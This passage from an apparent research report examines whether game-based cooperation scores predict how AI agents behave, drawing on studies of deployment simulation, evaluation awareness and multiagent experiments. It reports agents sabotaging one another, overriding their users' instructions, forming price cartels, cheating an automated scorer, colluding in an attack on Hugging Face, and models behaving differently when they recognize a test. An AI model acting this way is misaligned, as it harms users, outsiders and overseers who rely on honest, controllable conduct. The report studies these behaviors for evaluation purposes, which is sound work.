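Phylogenetic regression keeps every model but uses the tree to set how similar the models' behavior should be after accounting for their game scores. If two close relatives both behave better than their scores predict, the regression counts this as less than two independent pieces of evidence. Differences between relatives are also informative, because the effects of what they both inherited cancel out. The estimate therefore draws on whether models that score higher than their relatives also behave better than them, as well as on differences between families.

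A regression that allows for both within-family correlations can recover much of the lost precision. If both are 0.5, it estimates the effect about as precisely as 41 independent models would, rather than 26. A simpler version gives each family its own term, but *Computational Typology* points out that such terms ignore the structure inside a family. They would treat two versions of one DeepSeek model as no more closely related than two DeepSeek models trained separately.

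The gain depends on two assumptions. The first is that models close together on the tree behave alike, which DeepSeek's two versions give some reason to doubt. The second is that game scores relate to conduct in the same way within families as between them. Suppose a developer trains its models to cooperate in games and, separately, to treat partners well. A comparison between families would then show a relation that might not exist among that developer's own models. Researchers should therefore report the within-family and between-family estimates side by side before combining them.

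### More agents from the same models

Another way to get more cases is to build several agents from each model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied how much scaffolds affect task success, using 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks. The benchmarks' reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves.

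Changing the scaffold could change which model came out ahead. Agreement between the model rankings from different scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing research. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for the 0.15 estimate runs from near zero to 0.58. Adding more tasks, even an unlimited number, would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10.

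Testing each model with more scaffolds would help, because it averages out the advantage a model gets from a scaffold that happens to suit it. If one scaffold with unlimited tasks ranked models with a reliability of 0.5, the average over four would have a reliability of 0.8. If scaffolds affect conduct as much as they affect success, a study with one scaffold per model could miss a real link between game scores and conduct. A firm buying a finished agent has an easier task, because it can run the games on the complete agent, scaffold included.

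Testing 41 models in five scaffolds each gives 205 agents but still only 41 models. Hardy and colleagues count different reasoning settings of the same model separately, so even their total of 54 overstates the number of independent models.

Changing prompts or scaffolds within one model answers a causal question. If researchers randomly assign instructions to agents built on the same model, they can learn whether an instruction that raises its cooperation rate also reduces overdrafts. The answer may not help a buyer rank models:

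| | Cooperation rate | Months with an overdraft |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first instruction | 40% | 10% |
| Model A, second instruction | 60% | 6% |
| Model B, first instruction | 70% | 14% |
| Model B, second instruction | 90% | 10% |

Within each of these invented models, the instruction that raises cooperation also reduces overdrafts. Yet under either instruction, model B both cooperates more in the game and overdraws more often than model A. The questionnaire studies showed a similar difference between within-model and between-model results.

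Fine-tuned variants allow a stronger experiment. Researchers could train one copy of an open model to cooperate in games and another on unrelated material, then compare how agents built on the two copies treat their partners. A difference would show how the game training affected that model, but not that high-scoring models without such training behave well, because the training may change behavior through a different mechanism from the one that made those models cooperative.

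Repeating the experiment on a base model from each of 12 families would make the result more general. If the trained copy behaved better in 10 of the 12 pairs, the two-sided p-value would be 0.04. Twelve families are too few to detect a modest correlation between models, but can be enough to show that the change in training usually has the same effect.

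## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior before and after release

OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT and then compared the forecasts with the model's real conversations (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). None of the earlier studies of AI models in this report fixed a prediction and then checked it against a deployed model's behavior. OpenAI's study did not measure cooperation, and its data covered chats with users, not dealings between agents. But anyone testing a cooperation score will have to decide, as OpenAI did, when to fix the predictions, which simpler forecast to compare them with and how to score them.

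### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior and add any to the list of known ones.
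4. Have an AI grader check the replies for each kind, and freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

The grader flagged about 25 of every 100,000 simulated replies for hate, and this rate was the forecast. The real rate after release was 39 per 100,000. Using the same grader at both stages makes the two rates comparable, but any mistake the grader makes consistently will appear in both. An accurate forecast therefore shows that researchers can predict the grader's verdicts, which may differ from what people would call misbehavior.

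The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, from sexual content to lying about what a tool had returned. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes, but applied the method to the earlier releases in hindsight.

### Three hypotheses

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, which means they filed their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the outcomes. They predicted that:

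- their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had;
- their forecasts would be more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's older tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave;
- no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

To test the first hypothesis, the researchers compared the simulation with a naive baseline, a forecast that anyone could make from last year's figures. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (*p* = 0.66). It did better than the older tests in six of nine categories and on average (*p* = 0.047). However, the researchers had corrected an error in the older tests' estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory.

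OpenAI found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's conversations. This supports the third hypothesis only if its automated search catches anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The evidence that it does is a single, fairly common behavior in GPT-5.1, which the search would have found before release.

The simulation looked better at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Among changes of at least 1.5-fold in categories that the older tests also covered, it got the direction right for 12 of 13, compared with 7 of 13 for the older tests. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where they had recorded no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation got nine of ten right and the older tests got seven. Only four of the 13 changes involved GPT-5.4, of which the simulation got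 all four right and the older tests got two.

Counting only large changes also makes the simulation look too good compared with the naive baseline, which assumes that rates won't change from the previous model. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were closer to the actual rates than GPT-5.2's rates were in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The baseline is bound to do badly in categories that change a lot, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

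The averages also depend on the scoring rule. If *p* is the forecast rate and *q* the observed one, the penalty per reply is

−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

This rule rewards honest forecasts, because the penalty is lowest when *p* equals *q*. But it gives common behaviors far more weight than rare ones. The forecast for fabricated facts was 127 per 100,000 and the real rate was 322, while for extremism the forecast was 1.3 and the real rate was 4.6. The extremism forecast was further off as a ratio, but the miss on fabricated facts added about 40 times as much to the penalty. In a study of purchasing agents, this rule would barely penalize a score that failed to predict rare thefts of deposits. Researchers who care most about rare harms should give them more weight and choose the weights before seeing any outcomes.

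### Why a correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehavior are always more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and a large gap was predictable from GPT-5.2's rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that reuse GPT-5.2's rates.

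A more informative test is whether the simulation predicted how the rates would change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was only about 0.4, or about 0.7 without the worst forecast. These figures may be somewhat high, because noise in GPT-5.2's rates affects both the predicted and the actual change.

Researchers studying cooperation could easily make the same mistake. If they pooled outcomes such as late replies, overdrafts and stolen deposits, they would get a high correlation merely by predicting that every agent replies late more often than it steals. A firm choosing between two models needs to know which will overdraw less, so researchers should calculate the correlation across models separately for each outcome.

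### A 21-fold error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation had predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of the errors by having GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main fault was a difference between their software and ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed it.

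Comparing one simulation with another cancels some of this error. Simulations put the harassment rate at 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, which is closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 was. Making the same adjustment in all nine categories with published figures reduces the typical error from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold. Assuming that rates don't change between models gives an error of 1.6-fold. The gain is small and was found in hindsight, but OpenAI adopted the same kind of comparison in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast, for example, that the new model would misrepresent its work as complete about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

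### What researchers knew when they fixed their forecasts

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the two weeks of conversations that they used as the outcome. Nobody on the team looked at those outcomes until April 21. The categories, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests stayed the same, but the results changed at each stage:

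| Forecasts | *p* against GPT-5.2's rates | *p* against older tests |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April 20, with errors corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts were made entirely in advance, and they didn't clearly beat either alternative. The first column changed between April and the final analysis only because the team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, when it was 267.7. Correcting the rate moved the simulation's average penalty from below the naive baseline's to above it. A mistake in the baseline can affect the comparison as much as one in the forecast, so researchers should publish the counts behind both.

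The timing determines which kinds of error a study can rule out:

| Design | State of the outcomes when researchers fix the prediction | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | Recorded and seen | They pick the games, outcomes or controls that happen to fit |
| Retrospective, with later cases held out | Recorded, but not used for fitting | They pick the method that happens to do best on the later cases |
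| Outcome-blinded | Recorded but unseen | Readers must trust that nobody looked, and news about the release may have influenced the forecast |
| Prospective | Not yet happened | The model or its scaffold may change before the outcomes arrive |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested their predictions on later cases, as medical researchers do with patients in temporal validation. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and built a method for predicting missing scores from known ones. They then predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release and five of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points, slightly more than the 4.6 points when they hid scores at random. They kept only one model from each group of near-duplicates, because the method could otherwise have copied one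 model's score from another.

Capability scores are easy to predict because two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. Conduct toward other agents may be much less regular. Researchers could test this by relating game scores to overdrafts for models released up to June, then predicting overdrafts for agents built on later models. However, most later models would belong to the same families as models in the first group, so the test would not show whether game scores predict overdrafts for developers with no models in that group.

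GPT-5.4 is the only one of these ChatGPT releases with a published comparison between blinded forecasts and outcomes, and one model gives little idea of how well the method would work on the next. Repeated forecasts are hard to keep comparable. OpenAI also estimated rates of disallowed content before releasing GPT-5.5, but it later said that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts of misaligned behavior for that model because it had changed its simulation too much in the meantime.

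### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it by asking GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as tests or real use, and by having monitors read its reasoning:

| | Tests of alignment | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classified the record as a test | At least 98.9% | 5.4% |
| The reasoning mentioned a test of alignment | 1.2%–26.8% | 0.018% |
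| The reasoning considered how somebody would grade or oversee the model | 62%–76% | 0.12% |

Simulated conversations were close to real ones on all three measures. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. A payoff table with two labeled moves would probably be just as easy to recognize.

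A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior, but the monitors judged that this awareness influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. This influence would distort a ranking by cooperation score if some models reacted to being tested more than others.

This problem has become harder to avoid with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. Transformer reported that Astra recognized more often that it was being tested by Apollo, an outside evaluator, so Apollo didn't consider Astra's low rate of misbehavior in those tests substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

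Realistic material doesn't remove every cue that a model is being tested. According to a comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models mention tests when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulations. In a cooperation game, a partner that suddenly breaks an agreement might arouse the same suspicion, and the agent could then behave unusually well just when researchers most want to see its normal behavior.

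### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers usually can't replay a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that participants had agreed to share. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the misbehavior rates in those replies with the rates in real use.

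Across all models and categories, the correlation was 0.65. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, so that the result would not depend on some kinds of misbehavior always being more common than others. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which is encouraging, but it is based on five related models from one developer. In the main study, predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, while predictions from recent private data were off by a factor of 1.75.

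The substitute worked worst for the behavior most like that of agents. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories connected to using tools or finishing long tasks, such as claiming to work in the background, and the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, so these conversations contain little that resembles a month of dealings between a buyer and a supplier.

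### When the other side reacts

The ChatGPT study excluded conversations from business accounts, the coding tool Codex and the API (through which outside developers run OpenAI's models), so even OpenAI's private data left out most of the agents that firms build. A study of purchasing agents would need records from such sources and would have to judge whole transactions, including payments, instead of single replies.

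The method regenerates only one reply, and in early experiments with chats, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating more. This may not hold for agents, because a partner with its own interests reacts to how the agent treats it. Suppose a new model tries to overdraw in 2% of cases after a friendly message from its partner and in 20% after a hostile one. If the old model's partners sent hostile messages 10% of the time, replaying those records gives a forecast of 3.8%. If the new model's blunter manner leads its partners to send hostile messages 40% of the time, the real rate will be 9.2%, so the forecast would be far too low even if every simulated reply were realistic.

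Researchers would therefore have to simulate the partner too. OpenAI faced a similar problem with coding agents, whose tools respond to what the agents do. It had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original code, past tool responses and the record of the original session. When a judge model had to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator didn't have access to this material. The simulation predicted that serious misbehavior would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored internal use. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction wasn't purely a forecast.

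Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the record of the original session helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one. These cases matter most for cooperation. If the old agent always shared the budget evenly, its records don't show how the supplier's agent would respond to an overdraft.

A simulated partner's reactions would therefore need their own check against real ones. *Memphis* (2026) made a similar check of a simulated world in which an agent works on a task over many turns, comparing how often eight kinds of setback occurred there and in a real-world attempt. The 90% intervals overlapped for six of them. The other two, long rides overrunning and first requests for an item failing, were more common in the simulation. For purchasing agents, researchers could compare how often real and simulated suppliers retaliate, forgive or leave after an overdraft. With only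 a few real cases, overlapping intervals would be weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, and a simulated supplier that forgives too easily could make a greedy model look harmless.

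## Which outcomes of real agent interactions to predict

OpenAI counted flagged replies, each from a single model. Interactions between agents are harder to score, because both sides affect the outcome and the people behind the agents may want different things. Anthropic published two experiments in 2026, one in which agents fought over a codebase and one in which they traded employees' belongings. Both show how much the assessment of an agent depends on the criterion used.

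### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict that researchers set up between three copies of one Claude model. They gave each copy its own machine and told all three to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine. One copy had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

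All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them deliberately, and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- *Force*: an agent locks the others out.
- *Passivity*: all but one of the agents give up.
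- *Truce*: all the agents agree on a resolution.
- *Not settled*: the conflict is still going on after four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

With 120 runs, the 98% has a sampling error of only a few percentage points (the 95% interval is about 94% to almost 100%). But all 120 runs repeat one conflict, so we can learn little from them about other conflicts. A blog commentary, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), adds that the researchers gave the agents both contradictory tasks and administrator rights, a combination that is rare in normal use. The 98% therefore can't be used to estimate how often conflicts between deployed agents end peacefully.

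Truces also took very different forms. In many runs, the agents apologized, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the performance of the three versions and keep the winner. The Rust agent expected Rust to win, and reasoned that it should avoid appearing to have picked the measures to suit itself. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted defeat and dropped their users' instructions.

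The agents' failure was to settle the matter without asking the three users. The commentary's objection is that two of them didn't get what they had asked for, but no outcome could have satisfied all three. Researchers should record separately whether anyone used force before a truce and whether a human made the final decision. Anthropic doesn't report who classified the runs or how well raters agreed, and raters could easily disagree about a lockout that an agent later reversed.

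### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and each employee got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees carried out the 186 deals that agents made in one of the all-Opus markets, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

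| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of deals (1 to 7, where 4 is even) | 4.05, against 4.06 for Haiku |

The price differences are large for a market where the median item cost $12, yet people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that chance could explain. A researcher who relied on satisfaction or complaints would have concluded that the two models did equally well.

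A price divides the gain from a deal and depends on how well each agent bargains, so Opus's better prices don't show that it is more or less cooperative. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Suppose the bike was worth $30 to the seller and $80 to the buyer. Either sale then creates $50 of joint gain, of which the seller gets $8 with Haiku and $35 with Opus. Joint gain depends on whether agents find the deals worth making.

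### Seven criteria compared

The ratings below are judgments based on these experiments and the studies in earlier sections. Relevance means how much an outcome reveals about the way an agent treats the other side.

| Criterion | Relevance | Observability | Frequency | Resistance to gaming | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Low | High | High | Low | High |
| Joint gain | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
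| Promises kept | High | Medium | High | Medium | High if the terms are explicit |
| Damage to the other side's work | High | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | High for the act, low for the intent |
| Costly help | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Human intervention | Medium | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Complaints | Medium | High | Low | Low | Low |

Whether agents keep their promises looks like the best main outcome to predict. Almost every order contains a promise, so a study could collect enough cases much sooner than it could for rare conflicts. If an agent promises 200 parts by Friday, delivery records show whether it delivered them, so the study doesn't need an AI judge, whose errors might happen to make the game scores look more predictive than they are. An agent could improve its record by promising very little, so researchers should also record how many promises it makes and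 how much they matter.

Damage is a good second criterion. To measure it, researchers need system records of which account did what. Messages alone are poor evidence, because some agents in the codebase experiment disguised their attacks as somebody else's. The rate should be damage per occasion on which two agents needed the same file, because an agent that never touches anyone else's files can't damage them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, for example, up to 80 agents built a fantasy game together. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also working on shared files.

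Human intervention can be a good or a bad sign, so researchers should count the two kinds separately. An agent behaves well when it asks its user to resolve contradictory instructions, but it has failed when an engineer has to restore work it deleted. Researchers should also note each firm's rules, since a firm that requires approval for every payment will record many interventions whichever model it uses.

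Help that requires a sacrifice is closest to what many cooperation games measure, but it is hard to observe because researchers have to know what the helper gave up. Task completion is easy to record but also easy to fake. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs of long tasks.

### Why joint success isn't enough

Teams succeed for many reasons besides cooperation. Anthropic had 45 agents share a forum while they looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A team of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws and a team of Opus 4.8 agents found 41. Both teams had the same setup, so much of the gap may come from skill at finding flaws.

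Independent Mythos Preview agents found only 21 flaws, but cooperation may explain little of the difference. The team used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside the directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token.

Task difficulty also affects which outcomes are useful to predict. All the fantasy games were bad, so judging teams by the finished game would have shown little difference between agents that abandoned conflicting changes and agents that merged them.

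Comparing a team with a single agent that has the same information removes much of this problem. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favored the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that pointed to the right one. For most models, groups chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, and Mythos 5 groups did so about 85% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so most of the groups' errors must have come from how they shared and weighed information. The comparison still doesn't show whether an agent would give anything up for a partner.

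### Cooperation at somebody else's expense

Agents can work together smoothly while harming people who have no say. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each buying it at the same wholesale price and trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still used a public list to match prices to the penny.

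Suppose the wholesale price is $10 and customers buy 100 units. If the sellers agree to raise their price from $11 to $15 and sales don't fall, their joint profit rises from $100 to $500, and customers pay $400 more. The cartel would score very well on the sellers' joint gain. It would also score well on promises kept, provided that nobody undercuts the agreed price.

Researchers make a different error if they count every conflict that ends quietly as a success. An agent that always gives way to an exploiter will then get a perfect score, even if its partner overdraws their shared budget every month and the agent pays the difference with its own firm's money. The passive endings in the codebase experiment are similar, since the one agent that refused to stop got its way.

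To avoid both errors, researchers can record how each action affects the partner, the agent's own principal and outsiders. An action would count as cooperative only if it helps the partner without depriving the principal or outsiders of anything they were entitled to. A discount the firm has authorized would qualify, but a price cartel or paying for a partner's overdrafts without permission would not.

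Being hard to exploit and dealing fairly can also conflict. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. In this test, Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training against adversarial agents, and the behavior disappeared when it left both out of Opus 4.8's training. Averaging resistance to exploitation and fair dealing into one score could have hidden a decline in the second behind an improvement in the first.

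### Agents that gave up their own task

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tasks found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents wrote and did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

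Some agents ran what the investigators call self-risking experiments, tests that would probably ruin an agent's own task but could show the others how to cheat the automated scorer. Certain agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressing them hard to take part. One agent agreed to a test and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent apparently then ran the test.

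How much such an agent sacrificed depends on the chance of success it thought it still had. An agent that expects to succeed half the time gives up half a completed task on average, while one that expects to succeed 1% of the time gives up a hundredth of a task. If the test raises the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, the group gains three completed tasks either way. Both agents are contributing to a public good, but the second one's choice is weak evidence that it would make a large sacrifice. Several of the volunteers that Wijk and colleagues quote believed that their own chances were already close to zero, although one still had a very large budget.

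In these cases, agents seem to give something up to help each other, but a study meant to guide buyers shouldn't count that as cooperation. The agents helped their peers cheat on tests that OpenAI had set them, and the wider effort harmed another company. Keeping the promise should also count against the agent, because a firm would not want its purchasing agent to abandon an order when other agents asked it to. Wijk and colleagues found a few agents that considered alerting a human but none that did, whereas many agents in the codebase experiment turned to people.

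In November, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reported three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University:

- Training to be agreeable makes models give in to pressure.
- Models learn self-sacrifice from the human writing they train on.
- Some training rewards agents for a group's result instead of their own.

Rubin presents these explanations as hypotheses, and they imply different behavior from a purchasing agent. If the cause is agreeableness, the agent might also give in to a supplier's agent that keeps demanding early payment. If the cause is training for group results, it might help its teammates but not a supplier with other interests. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training models to work under another agent's direction was important in making them defer to other agents. That fits the third explanation best, though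 such training could also teach a model to comply with whoever gives orders. Researchers could separate the two by varying whether the same request comes once or repeatedly, and whether it comes from a teammate or a stranger.

### Separating an agent from its partner

An agent's record depends on whom it has dealt with. Psychologists who study how people treat one another have a method for this, the social relations model. It divides agent *i*'s treatment of agent *j* into four parts:

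*x*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *α*ᵢ + *β*ⱼ + *γ*ᵢⱼ

Here *μ* is the overall average. The actor effect *α*ᵢ is how *i* tends to treat everyone, and the partner effect *β*ⱼ is how everyone tends to treat *j*. The pair effect *γ*ᵢⱼ is whatever is particular to *i*'s treatment of *j*. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of promises that agents built on one model kept to agents built on another:

| | To model A | To model B | To model C | Average | Actor effect |
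|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 65 | 55 | 70 | +10 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Model C | 65 | 55 | 30 | 50 | −10 |
| Average | 75 | 60 | 45 | 60 | |
| Partner effect | +15 | 0 | −15 | | |

Suppose model A keeps more promises than model B to every partner. One firm's agent uses model A and deals only with model C, while another firm's agent uses model B and deals only with model A. In the firms' records, the first agent keeps 55% of its promises and the second keeps 70%, so model B looks better.

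The pair effect is the difference between the observed rate and the rate expected from the actor and partner effects. Given its own actor and partner effects, model C should keep 60 − 10 − 15 = 35% of its promises to its own copies. It keeps 30%, so the pair effect is −5. This could be noise, and researchers can't check that with only one figure per pair. They would need several separate batches of interactions between the same two models.

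A game score meant to describe a model's own behavior should predict the actor effect. Buyers also have reason to care about the partner effect, because other agents keep 75% of their promises to model A but only 45% to model C.

Tests that pair a model with its own copies can't separate actor, partner and pair effects. In the example, model A keeps 90% of its promises to its copies and model C keeps 30%. Of that 60-point gap, 20 points come from actor effects, 30 from partner effects and 10 from pair effects. The codebase experiment always used copies, so the differences in truce rates between Claude models may be larger or smaller than those a firm would see when its agent meets other models.

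Another problem with truces is that both sides reach them together. Researchers can estimate how much each model adds to the chance of a truce, but they can't separate the effect of its own conduct from the effect of the conduct it brings out in others. Breaking a promise or deleting files is something one agent does to another, which is another reason to prefer these outcomes as criteria.

Project Deal comes closer to a full design, because Opus and Haiku agents met as both buyers and sellers. The estimates of $2.68 for sellers and $2.45 for buyers are like an actor effect and a partner effect on the price. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the buyer estimate, which is based on prices for the same item. The gap may be larger because the two kinds of buyer bought different things, or because Opus did especially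 well against Haiku. Anthropic's post doesn't give the averages for Haiku sellers, which would help show which explanation is right.

### Which game for which outcome

Karlan's study of Peruvian borrowers suggested choosing a game whose incentives resemble those of the job. For the outcomes in this section, the closest matches are:

| Outcome | Temptation | Closest game |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering or refunding after payment | Keep what the partner has already handed over | Trust game, as Player B |
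| Using a shared budget or job queue | Take more while the others bear most of the cost | Common pool |
| Doing risky or tedious work for a group | Leave it to the others | Public goods |
| Repeated trade in which both sides can cut corners | Cheat while the partner delivers | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Conflicting changes to one codebase | Stand firm and hope the other gives way | Chicken |
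| Agreeing on a price | Take a bigger share of the gain | Bargaining game |

The job queue can fail even when no agent is hostile. When Anthropic asked agents to manage queues on a system with limited capacity and no way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma from *CoopEval* turns it into Chicken. A player who cooperates against a defector then gets 1 instead of 0, and mutual defection gives both players 0 instead of 1. This makes cooperating the better reply to a defector, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Similarly, when two agents make conflicting changes to a program, one may do better to stop than to keep fighting and leave the program unusable.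 A selfish agent could therefore defect in every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and still back down in a codebase.

The price cartel is a Prisoner's Dilemma among the sellers. Each would gain by undercutting the others, but all earn more if nobody does. Models that cooperate a lot in the game might therefore be the most likely to overcharge customers. Researchers should say in advance whether they expect a high score to predict good or bad conduct.

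Anthropic also had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where they could talk to each other. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut their total rewards. Anthropic didn't publish those results by model, so readers can't check whether the models that cooperated most in the game also made peace over the codebase.

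## Public records of agents dealing with other agents

To test whether game scores predict kept promises, researchers need records of agents that made promises to one another. Several large collections of agents' messages, code changes and payments are already public. A collection could support a validation study if it meets four requirements:

- *Model identity.* It names the model behind each agent, because a game score belongs to a model.
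- *Both sides.* It shows what each agent sent and did, so that researchers can tell which one broke an agreement.
- *Real stakes.* Somebody stands to lose money, working code or something else of value.
- *A recorded outcome.* It shows how the interaction ended, for example whether the goods arrived.

None of the collections below meets all four.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. It opened in January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Agents post in topic forums, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. Their owners set them up with OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents.

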